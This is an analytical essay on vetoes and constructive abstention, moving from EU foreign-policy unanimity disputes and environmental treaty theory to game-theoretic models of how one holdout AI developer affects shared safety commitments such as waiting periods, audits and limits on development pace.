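More generous terms for staying out could hardly have prevented Hungary from blocking the loan, since it already owed nothing. Hungary wanted something it could get only by threatening to block, and the loan gave it leverage because the other members wanted it so badly. Orbán lost power in April 2026. In late August, with the EU's veto still in place, the Government of the Netherlands' *Letter to Ms. Kaja Kallas* (2026) called the loan decision a milestone and noted that all 27 members had been united in supporting Ukraine at their June summit.

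Cyprus and the neutral states had objected to taking part themselves but could tolerate others going ahead, so an exemption met their objection. An exemption does nothing for a government that benefits from the power to block. Hungary has been in both positions, sometimes in the same month, so it is more useful to ask what a government could get for its consent to a particular decision than to sort governments into principled and opportunistic ones. The loan also shows that an exemption has to cover every step that needs unanimous consent. If five AI developers let a sixth stay out of a waiting period but still need its agreement to appoint the testers, the sixth can block them by refusing to agree.

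### The letter of the eleven

On 1 September 2026 Euronews reported that eleven governments had written to Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, to demand an end to "obstructive" vetoes. Germany led the campaign. Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden also signed. ANSA's *Eleven EU countries propose a 'handbook' for overcoming veto in foreign policy* called the document a non-paper, which is an informal text for discussion with no legal force. It contained five principles:

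- Governments should uphold sincere cooperation and mutual solidarity.
- They should use constructive abstention more often in place of a veto.
- They should not link foreign policy decisions to "substantially unrelated" matters.
- They should explore the options that the treaties already contain for moving from unanimity to qualified majority voting.
- A government that wants to prevent a majority decision should give "substantiated vital reasons".

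The last principle concerns the treaty's emergency brake. Liboreiro read it as applying to the switch to majority voting itself, but Euractiv, which saw a draft, linked it to decisions that can already be made by majority vote. Euractiv's reading fits the treaty better. Kurs' *Several EU countries want to restrict the use of veto*, which draws on Italian and Spanish news agencies, adds that the signatories want governments to raise objections early and limit them to specific provisions.

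The principle on unrelated matters would have ruled out the pipeline dispute as a reason to block the loan if it had applied to budget decisions. But the eleven proposed no penalty for ignoring it. They argued that the legal framework for all five principles was already in place and that governments only had to use it. Some had made a similar promise before, in the article that the German Federal Foreign Office published, to re-examine their own objections and see whether they could abstain constructively instead of voting no.

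Sixteen governments did not sign, including Hungary, Italy, Poland and all three Baltic states. Of the five countries known to have abstained constructively, only Austria signed. Ireland may have held back because it was chairing the Council at the time. Still, most of the governments that asked for more abstentions are not known to have used the rule themselves, and they would benefit mainly from other governments' abstentions.

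Support for majority voting had also shifted since 2023, when nine governments formed a group to promote it in foreign policy. Italy and Slovenia were founding members, according to Agence Europe's *Nine EU Member States launch 'Group of Friends'*. Slovenia still co-wrote the group's note in July 2025 (Council of the EU, *QMV in CFSP*, 2025). Thirteen months later, under a new prime minister, it blocked the statement on Israeli settlements. A government deciding whether to give up its veto has to consider that it may want it back after an election.

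Georgi Gotev objected to the letter in EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026). He called greater use of constructive abstention "useful diplomatic hygiene", but no substitute for a government's right to refuse a common position that it considers contrary to a vital interest. Constructive abstention does not remove this right, because a government can still vote no. The objection is stronger against a norm that governments should abstain rather than veto. For example, a state that depends on gas from a country the EU wants to punish gains little from being excused from applying the sanctions if that country responds by cutting off supplies to every EU member, including those that abstained.

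Jan Muś, an analyst of European integration, raised a different worry in EUalive's *CFSP* (2026). Unanimity gives small states unusual formal protection. Without it, a government must build coalitions and offer concessions, which large, rich states have more means to do. Muś still thought constructive abstention useful when members had already agreed on a strategic objective but one was unwilling to take part. Defenders of reform have tried to address such fears with a "sovereignty safety net", which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Taming national interests within the CFSP* describes as enhanced veto options on matters affecting national interests. That would reassure reluctant governments, but it would also give a government like Orbán's a new argument for refusing, unless someone could test whether the interest it cited was genuine.

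Foreign ministers discussed the letter in Ireland on 2 September. *Unity versus unanimity* (Bonini, 2026) reported that they could not take decisions because the meeting was informal. Kallas described the choice as one of "unity versus unanimity" and called for the EU to be more agile, while the Spanish, French and Romanian ministers pressed for faster decisions. No formal change is known to have followed by early December. Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* called a change unlikely in the short term, since governments would have to agree unanimously to extend majority voting. They cannot extend it to decisions with military or defence implications, where they have used constructive abstention most.

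## Finding out whether anyone can block the commitment

Constructive abstention gives European governments an alternative to a veto, but no AI developer can veto a voluntary pledge. A developer that dislikes the pledge can decline to sign, and the others can go ahead, as the first sixteen Seoul signatories did before four more companies joined. If pledges work this way, developers don't need an abstention clause to stop one of them from blocking the others.

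For many pledges the objection is correct. A company that publishes a safety policy or admits outside testers does some good even if its rivals do neither, so nobody can block such a pledge by refusing to join. Scholars of environmental treaties have encountered the same issue. The political scientist Arild Underdal argued in 1980 that international politics gives a veto to most states that oppose a new measure. According to Hovi and Sprinz in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, he narrowed the claim in 1998 to pivotal parties, those whose choice alone decides whether a commitment takes effect. Their example of a large state that was not pivotal is the United States, which repudiated the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases but could not prevent it from taking effect.

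Kyoto also shows that one party's refusal can give another the power to block an agreement. The protocol needed ratifications from industrialized countries that produced at least 55% of the group's 1990 emissions. The United States accounted for about 36% and Russia for about 17%, so once the United States left, the remaining countries could not reach 55% without Russia.

A drafter therefore has to look for pivotal parties before writing an abstention clause. Some of them may not be developers at all.

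### Drafting by consensus

Negotiators often work on a text until nobody objects to it. According to Underdal's "law of the least ambitious program", if states can act only by agreement among all the significant parties, and they judge the measure on its own merits, they will adopt only what is "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Underdal assumes that a decision needs the consent of every state it applies to, that states choose according to the consequences they expect, and that each state cares only about its own gains and losses.

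Suppose six developers, A to F, are negotiating a waiting period. The longest waits they would accept are 90, 75, 60, 45, 30 and 10 days respectively. If all six must agree, the wait will be 10 days, because F will accept nothing longer. If F stays out, the limit is E's 30 days. Multiplying the number of developers who join by the length of the wait gives a crude measure of how much waiting each agreement would produce.

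| Who adopts the text | Longest wait all of them accept | Total waiting |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 10 days | 60 developer-days |
| All but F | 30 days | 150 developer-days |
| A, B, C and D | 45 days | 180 developer-days |
| A, B and C | 60 days | 180 developer-days |
| A and B | 75 days | 150 developer-days |

F's departure more than doubles the total, although F no longer waits at all. E's departure adds a little more, and D's adds nothing. The example favors abstention because it assumes each developer would accept the same wait regardless of who else joined. In practice, E might accept 30 days only if F did too.

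F has no formal veto here, but it can dilute the text as long as the others insist on its signature. An abstention clause can remove that power if the other five are willing to adopt a stricter text without F. If they are not, F does better to keep negotiating, because it gets a ten-day wait that burdens it little and can still call itself a participant.

The Seoul commitments look like the kind of text Underdal's law predicts, because they let each company decide what level of risk was acceptable. This is weak evidence of dilution, though, since the drafters may have left the level open because nobody knew how to set a common one.

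Consensus is common in international environmental agreements. In a count of their decision rules reprinted by Hovi and Sprinz, unanimity and consensus made up 47% of the formal rules but 79% of those that states used in practice. A drafter who reads only the written procedure may therefore miss a veto. Rights to opt out or file an objection made up 10% of the formal rules and 7% of those used. Norway used such a right to exempt itself from the moratorium on commercial whaling that the International Whaling Commission adopted in 1982.

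The least willing party does not always get its way, even when a decision must be unanimous. When European governments negotiated a directive on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s, the United Kingdom was the least willing. Hovi and Sprinz recount that the other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone, and it then made concessions. Similarly, a developer that refuses a long wait alongside two others may give in once those two have settled.

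The order of voting can also matter. Suppose A wants a wait of 90 days and B wants 30, both prefer either wait to none, and neither can credibly threaten to walk out. If they vote on 90 days first, B can safely reject it, knowing that A will then accept 30. Likewise, A can reject 30 days if that vote comes first, knowing that B will then accept 90. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose between the more and the less ambitious text.

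Hovi and Sprinz also point out that Underdal's law concerns new agreements, where each state acts on its own if the talks fail. Once a measure is in force and continues until everyone agrees to change it, unanimity helps whoever wants to keep it. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the Council had imposed them, any permanent member could block their removal. A waiting period that lapses every year unless all participants renew it gives F an annual veto, while one that continues until they all agree to end it lets the strictest developer veto any weakening. The strictest developer's veto depends on how firmly participants are bound to stay, and companies have left voluntary commitments easily.

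### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment binds a developer only if named others, or enough others, do the same. If each of the five willing developers promises to wait only if all of its rivals wait, F can release all five from their promises by refusing to wait, without attending the negotiations or explaining why.

The largest developers have put milder conditions of this kind into their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

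Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that it might adopt the framework's protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection.

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if it could not make a model safe enough, though a footnote let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The revised policy lists measures that the company plans to take whatever its rivals do and, separately, measures that it thinks the whole industry should take. Rivals have considerable influence over whether Anthropic carries out the second list,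 since it has not promised to do so alone.

Developers revise these documents often, so a drafter needs to check the versions in force. The wording also determines what a hold-out has to do to free the others from their commitments. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, a rival's refusal to sign a pledge would not have freed anyone, because the condition concerned the release of a dangerous system without safeguards. A rival that signed and then broke its promise might have met that condition. Google DeepMind's condition depended on what others adopted, so it comes closer to letting one developer veto a commitment by refusing to join.

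Each of the three texts left its company to judge whether to relax its commitment, with no automatic release. F's power over these companies therefore depends partly on how much they want an excuse. A company that cites F's refusal as its reason for not waiting may have other reasons, and the other developers can test this by asking whether it would wait if F did.

An abstention clause cannot by itself remove a veto of this kind. If F abstains and the five have still promised to wait only if all six do, nobody waits. The five have to change their own promises, for example from "if all our rivals wait" to "if the other participants wait". They may be unwilling if F is their closest competitor. They fear what F will do, so terms of abstention that restrict its conduct might reassure them, such as a promise not to release a high-risk model without safeguards.

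### Joint limits on pace

In autumn 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made proposals for limiting the speed of AI development that depend more heavily on rivals. Altman and Brockman's plan would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each agreed limit. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. He also argued that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of training it to predict text. Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow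 down AI?* (2026) reported that the two companies agreed on measuring but not on the limit.

A joint limit therefore gives a leading developer several ways to block agreement. It can dispute the metric, reject the level of the limit, or keep its figures secret so that the others cannot tell whether it has stayed below the limit. A developer may dispute the metric in good faith. If Kaplan is right about gaming, a limit on perplexity would restrain developers much less than it appeared to, and agreeing to it quickly would be a mistake. But a developer that wanted no limit could raise the same technical objections indefinitely. An abstention clause would let the others agree on a metric without that developer, though they would still need its figures to know how far ahead it was.

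People outside the industry may also be able to stop such a limit. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Amodei, in the September essay that started the discussion, asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei thought some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

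On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. According to Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They want triple damages and an injunction.

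If the court granted the injunction, it would stop the participants even if F could abstain, because the plaintiffs object to the agreement between the companies that slow down, and that agreement would exist without F. F's promise not to obstruct might add to the legal trouble, since it would also be a promise between competitors. The government could deter a cautious company from talks by withholding a waiver, but a bolder company would hold them anyway, so the government's power to block the commitment depends on how much risk each company's lawyers will accept.

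### Legislatures and standards committees

Some of the bodies that might adopt an AI safety measure have formal vetoes. On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the US Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate's commerce committee, objected.

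The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz argued that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and wanted a role for "independent judges". Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that he also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and was working on his own bill with senators from both parties.

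The bill faced obstacles besides Cruz's objection, which blocked only a shortcut. Warner could still try to pass it through the ordinary procedure, which takes longer and in practice usually needs the support of 60 of the 100 senators. He promised to keep pushing, but that route also looked difficult. On the same day, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators would even be able to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

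An abstention clause would have made no difference. A senator who dislikes a bill but can live with it can already let it through by staying silent when a colleague asks for unanimous consent. Cruz did not want the bill to pass in that form, and an exemption would not have helped him because the duties would have fallen on developers. The voluntary commitments that AI executives signed at the White House the same day did not need any senator's consent.

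Committees that write technical standards usually seek consensus without giving each member a veto. Under the directives of ISO and IEC, the two largest international standards bodies, a final draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count.

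Suppose 24 participating members consider a draft standard for testing AI models, and no other members vote. Fourteen vote in favour, four vote against with reasons and six abstain. Of the 18 votes that count, 78% are in favour and 22% against, so the draft passes. If two of the abstainers had voted against it with reasons, 30% of the 20 votes would have been against and the draft would have failed. Those two members could therefore block the standard, but only by opposing it openly and explaining why.

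ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so a company whose national body abstained has no duty to escape. Constructive abstention could add only the promise not to obstruct. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023. For an association like this, a drafter would have to check the bylaws to see who can block a joint decision, and find out whether members ever vote or just talk until nobody objects.

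### The testing deal between OpenAI and Anthropic

When a commitment has only two parties, either can block it by declining. In September 2026 the news site The Information first reported such a case in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. The companies had already tested each other's models once, in a pilot whose results they published in August 2025. According to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary of the report by the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn, the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in 2026. Each company would have searched the other's models for flaws and dangers. It would have had access only to models already on the market, through the same kind of programming interface that customers use, and neither would have kept the other's data.

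Less is known about how the talks ended. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, quotes a podcast's summary of the coverage, in which the deal "was abandoned for unknown reasons". It is not publicly known which company withdrew, or whether both lost interest.

Ehsan offers some possible reasons, including that testing would show a rival where a model breaks and that the rival could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Neither of these fits the reported terms very well, because each company could already buy access to the other's released models, and the agreement would have barred both from keeping data. Liability, which Ehsan also raises, fits better. If a rival warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous and the company keeps selling it, anyone the model later harms can use the warning in court. A developer avoids such warnings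 by staying out of mutual testing. Elon Musk, who had suggested a similar scheme, remarked that the liability "would be enormous".

Whatever the reason, constructive abstention could not have saved the deal, because if one of two parties abstains, the other has nobody to test or be tested by. With *n* developers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that can test each other. Three developers form three pairs, and one pair remains if a developer abstains. Six developers form fifteen pairs, and ten remain after one abstention. A drafter who expects refusals should therefore try to bring in a third developer before writing terms for abstainers.

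### A checklist for the drafter

A commitment usually passes through several steps, and each may need a different party's consent. For every step the drafter should ask who can stop it, by what means, and whether an abstention clause would remove that power. The answers for the six developers' sixty-day waiting period might look like this:

| Step | Who can stop it | By what means | Would an abstention clause remove the power? |
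|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the text | Any developer in the talks | Holding out for a shorter wait | Yes, if the others will adopt the text without it |
| Starting to wait | F, if the others wait only when all six do | Refusing to wait | Only if the others also change that condition |
| Appointing the testers | F, if all six must approve them | Withholding approval | Only if abstainers have no say in appointments |
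| Keeping within competition law | A court | An injunction | No |
| Writing the wait into law | Legislators | Objecting or voting against | No |
| Relaxing the wait later | The strictest participant, if changes need unanimity | Refusing the change | No, and the drafter may want to keep this veto |

If every answer in the last column is no, F has no veto, so an abstention clause would not remove one. The most the others could gain from the clause is F's promise not to obstruct them.

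## Working out what one abstainer does to everyone's incentives

An abstention clause can remove a developer's veto, but it also changes what the other developers gain by signing, and that change can undo the effect of removing the veto. A small game with invented numbers is enough to work out both effects.

Suppose each of the six developers decides whether to comply with a safety measure. Complying costs a developer 4, counting both money and lost time. Each developer that complies gives all six, itself included, a benefit of 1. If *k* developers comply, the payoffs are:

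payoff for complying = *k* − 4

payoff for staying out = *k*

A developer that complied alone would give up 4 to get back 1. If all six comply, each gets 6 − 4 = 2, and if none do, each gets 0.

One developer's safety work probably benefits its rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives two reasons. Safety research spills over to other companies, and a disaster at one developer, comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, would damage the whole industry's reputation.

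### Signing under a veto, abstaining for free

Under unanimity, one refusal leaves all six developers with a payoff of 0. Each developer is therefore pivotal, and it signs because it gets 2 by signing and 0 by refusing.

Now suppose any developer can abstain without charge while the rest carry on. If F alone abstains, it gets 5 and the others get 1 each. F keeps the 4 it would have given up by complying and loses only the 1 its own compliance would have brought it. F is therefore better off by 3 if it abstains, however many others comply, and the same is true of each of A to E.

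| Developers complying | Each complier gets | Each abstainer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | – |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If all six reason this way, nobody complies and everyone ends up with 0, just as if one of them had used a veto.

### Honest and pretended objections

Suppose instead that complying would cost F 8, perhaps because its training schedule makes a sixty-day wait unusually expensive. If all six complied, F would get 6 − 8 = −2. If the commitment requires unanimity, F refuses and everyone gets 0. With an abstention clause, F stays out and gets 5, while the other five get 1 each. The total is then 10, compared with 8 if F had complied, because F's compliance would cost 8 and produce benefits of only 6.

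The clause therefore lets the measure go ahead when an objector's costs really are high. But F also gets 5 by abstaining if its true cost is 4, so it has an incentive to claim that the cost is 8. The drafter can't tell from the objection which cost is true.

How much this matters depends on how likely F is to be sincere. Assume that only F may abstain and that the other five will comply in any case. Let *p* be the probability that F's true cost is 8. Without the clause, each of the five gets 2 if F's cost is 4 and 0 if it is 8, for an expected payoff of 2(1 − *p*). With the clause, F always abstains and each of the five gets 1, so they should want the clause only if *p* is above one half.

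A regulator who cares only about how many developers comply would accept the clause at a much lower *p*. The expected number of compliers is 6(1 − *p*) without the clause and always five with it, so the regulator prefers the clause once *p* exceeds one sixth. Between one sixth and one half, the public and the participating companies disagree, because only the companies pay for the measure. A charge for abstaining might separate the two kinds of objector, if the drafter can set it at the right level.

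### When the abstainer takes business

The game so far leaves out competition. Suppose each abstainer also takes 1 unit of business from each complier. If F alone abstains, F gets 5 + 5 = 10 and each of the other five gets 5 − 4 − 1 = 0, which wipes out their gain from the commitment. If E abstains as well, the remaining four lose 2 each.

Rivalry also removes what the other five developers would gain by letting an honest objector abstain. The clause prevents a veto, but their payoff is 0 with or without one. They might still comply out of concern for the public, but they have no commercial reason to.

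### Which coalitions hold together

Whether cooperation breaks down depends on how the remaining members respond when one leaves. Economists who study environmental treaties call a coalition stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. They usually assume that those who remain reconsider after a departure.

If the signatories in the game without rivalry keep the measure only when it leaves them better off than having none, the coalition shrinks from six developers to five and then holds. Four signatories would drop the measure, since they get nothing from it. Five would keep it, and none of them would leave, because a departure would end the measure and reduce the leaver's payoff from 1 to 0. The sixth developer would not join, because it gets 5 outside and would get 2 inside.

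With rivalry, even five signatories gain nothing from the measure, so they drop it as soon as F abstains. All six developers are therefore pivotal, as they were under unanimity, and an honest objection from any of them ends the commitment.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled treaties that no third party can enforce, including as a game that countries repeat indefinitely. He concluded that such treaties can do little to improve on separate action when many countries share a resource. Extending the six-developer game to twenty developers with the same costs and benefits illustrates this. The stable coalition would still have only five members, and the other fifteen would free-ride. Each complier would get 1, compared with 16 if all twenty complied.

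Frontier AI has few leading developers, which makes it easier for a coalition to hold. Later economists have found that much larger coalitions can hold if the cost of doing more rises slowly. Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which does not fit the pessimistic version of the theory, in which only small coalitions hold.

Even a stable coalition of five is hard to start, because each developer would rather be the one outside it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses the same kind of temptation for two firms that can each stop developing for good. In this model, when the risk of disaster is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, similarly said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too.

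If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. But if the news takes time, the rival keeps advancing after the first firm stops, so each prefers to stop second. With very slow news, neither may ever stop. Faster detection doesn't always help when the firms also doubt each other's rationality, because each may lose so little by waiting for the other that neither stops first. Very fast detection solves this problem too. Developers that expect to be able to sign later may also delay because they lose little by waiting.

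### Benefits that outsiders miss

An abstainer in the game enjoys everything the compliers produce. It would behave differently if the benefit were excludable, meaning that participants could withhold it from outsiders. Suppose abstainers get nothing from the measure and five developers comply. If F's true cost is 4, it gets 2 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it joins. If its cost is 8, it would get −2 by joining, so it stays out. An excludable benefit therefore separates honest objectors from those pretending to object, without anyone examining F's accounts.

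The participants need to withhold only part of the benefit from outsiders. If outsiders miss a fraction *e* of it, a developer that is only pretending to object gets 5(1 − *e*) by staying out and 2 by joining, so it joins once *e* exceeds 60%.

Kölliker (2001), in *Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union?*, used this distinction to explain what happens when some EU members cooperate more closely and others stay out. According to the theory, outsiders are most likely to join eventually when the benefit is excludable and grows with the number of participants. They are least likely to join when the policy involves a common pool, where whatever outsiders take leaves less for everyone else. Three of the four policies in the study had strong features of the first kind and succeeded: monetary union, the Schengen area of passport-free travel, and the Dublin Convention on asylum claims. The fourth,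 tax harmonization, was a common-pool problem and had proved extremely difficult. A government that keeps taxes low can draw companies and savings from countries that have agreed to raise theirs, much as F takes business from developers that wait.

Holzinger and Schimmelfennig, in *Differentiated Integration in the European Union*, draw on an analysis by Thomas Gehring to explain how Schengen attracted new members. Once some governments had settled the rules, the others could accept them or do without passport-free travel. Stricter checks at the area's outer border also burdened countries that stayed out. This gave governments that were already fairly close to the Schengen rules a reason to join.

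Kölliker later tested the theory on 15 cases in five policy areas and found support for it. But Holzinger and Schimmelfennig point out that it leaves out ideology and domestic politics. According to the theory, monetary union should have attracted the countries that had opted out. It didn't, and they attribute this partly to governments expecting to lose referendums. A developer's managers might likewise refuse a commitment they regard as wrong in principle, even if joining would benefit the company.

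An excludable benefit may also become harder to withhold over time. In *From Club to Commons*, Anghel and Jones (2025) argue that the EU began as a club with benefits only for members, but soon had to manage shared resources that it could not easily deny to outsiders.

### Four kinds of AI measure

Nobody appears to have applied this theory to AI commitments, so where each measure belongs is a matter of judgement.

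Incident sharing most resembles Schengen. If developers report failures and near misses to one another, they can keep the reports from outsiders, and the reports become more useful as more developers contribute. A developer that abstains loses access and takes little business from the participants, so they can let it stay out and expect it to reconsider. The incentive to join is weakest for the most serious reports. If A discovers a dangerous flaw that F's models probably share, withholding the warning would punish F but also endanger everyone else, so the participants would probably tell F, and F may count on being told.

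Outside audits produce both excludable and non-excludable benefits. Customers who want an audited model have to buy from a participant, but the industry's better reputation also benefits F. Participants lose little ground to F if audits can run alongside normal work, but an audit that delays a release by months begins to resemble a limit on pace.

Weight security means protecting a model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Each developer has a private reason to protect its weights, since a thief could compete with it. Unlike in the game, the public benefit does not add up developer by developer. If thieves can take an equally capable model from F, the other five developers' heavy spending has not kept that capability out of the wrong hands. In the extreme case, everyone gets the benefit of 6 if all six comply and nothing otherwise. No developer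 would then free-ride, because its own refusal would destroy the benefit. But one honest objector with a frontier model would also destroy it, even if an abstention clause let the other five go ahead. F's abstention matters much less if its models are well behind the others.

Abstention does the most harm when the shared commitment limits the pace of development. Such a limit combines free-riding with rivalry, so it resembles tax harmonization more than Schengen. The amount of harm depends on how strongly the remaining developers react, and several economists have tried to model that reaction.

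### One developer slows and two keep racing

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a constant share of its computing power to use for research that makes its models more capable. It devotes 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the models reach each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three, but a developer that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

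Gan summarizes the incentive to race as a hurdle, the amount of cumulative danger that another month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it:

hurdle for a racing developer = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

hurdle under a common rule = *r*

Here *N* is the number of developers, 3, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. The prize is half of the total value at stake (*π* = 0.5). The last term, *κ* = 0.075, measures how much an early finish helps. At this value, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The racing hurdle is therefore 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

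The formula's two parts correspond to the two problems in the six-developer game. *Nr* exceeds *r* because each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, which is a form of free-riding. The second part comes from rivalry for the prize and is ten times as large.

The starting figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, three developers racing at full speed finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan assumed that they put 50% of their compute into research and set *κ* so that 50% was their best choice. A shared rule that maximized the developers' joint value would cut research to 0.06% of compute, stretch the takeoff to 69 months, and lower the probability of catastrophe to 6%.

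Gan then held one developer to a lower share and worked out how its two rivals would respond.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe risk with one restrained | Catastrophe risk if all three are restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the first row, one developer almost stops its research, and its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls by 18 percentage points, about 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

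When one developer drops back, its rivals may slow down or speed up. They are more likely to win the prize and have more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages caution, but they are also in a closer contest with each other, which encourages speed. Gan shows that, for small amounts of restraint, the push toward caution is stronger only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each developer keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of developers. With three developers, the prize must be more than three times that value. With six, by the same formula, it must be more than twenty-four times, so a small step back by one would probably make the other five go faster.

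The table describes one developer restraining itself while two race. Constructive abstention would produce the reverse, with most developers restrained and one racing. Gan does not report that case, but the model's formulas allow a rough estimate. Suppose two developers keep to the coordinated pace and the third abstains. If the abstainer kept 50% of its compute in research, the probability of catastrophe would be about 40%. But it would finish more than four years before the others and almost certainly win the prize, so it could slow down. Its best choice would be to put between 3% and 4% of its compute into research, which would lower the probability of catastrophe to about 17%.

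The same estimate gives each developer's expected payoff, if the value it keeps without the prize counts as 1:

| Outcome | Each complier | Abstainer | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | – | about 0.5 each | 75% |
| All three comply | about 1.6 | – | 6% |
| Two comply, one abstains | about 0.85 | about 2.7 | about 17% |

The pattern is the same as in the six-developer game without rivalry. The compliers do better than if everyone raced, but the abstainer does best, so each developer would like to be the abstainer. The estimate also assumes that the two compliers are firmly bound. Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to keep to the coordinated pace would not hold even if all three developers made it, since each would gain by speeding up again.

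Many people think 75% is far too high, and Gan also recalculates the model with a full-speed risk of 25%. A common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8%. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, 6.9 times the hurdle under the common rule. Rivalry also explains less of the gap between racing and coordination. Removing rivalry first, before free-riding, closes 91% of the gap in the 75% case and 69% in the 25% case. These shares depend heavily on the order of removal. Averaged over both orders, they are 65% and 44%, so free-riding is slightly the larger problem at the lower level of risk.

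These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on some of the assumptions. The model assumes that developers choose one research share and keep it for the whole takeoff, even if a rival pulls away. It also assumes that they earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, so they have less to lose by stopping almost all research, and that the danger ends when the takeoff does. The assumed 50% research share cannot be an equilibrium if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, although these do not assume a full-speed takeoff. The model is better evidence for its general result, that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, than for any particular percentage. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord, which sets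 no limit on speed.

### Why the others may need to race back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on where the danger of racing lies in relation to two cutoffs:

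lower cutoff = (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

upper cutoff = (1 − *g*)*α*

With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. Above 1, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a leading firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or keeping pace with safety can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

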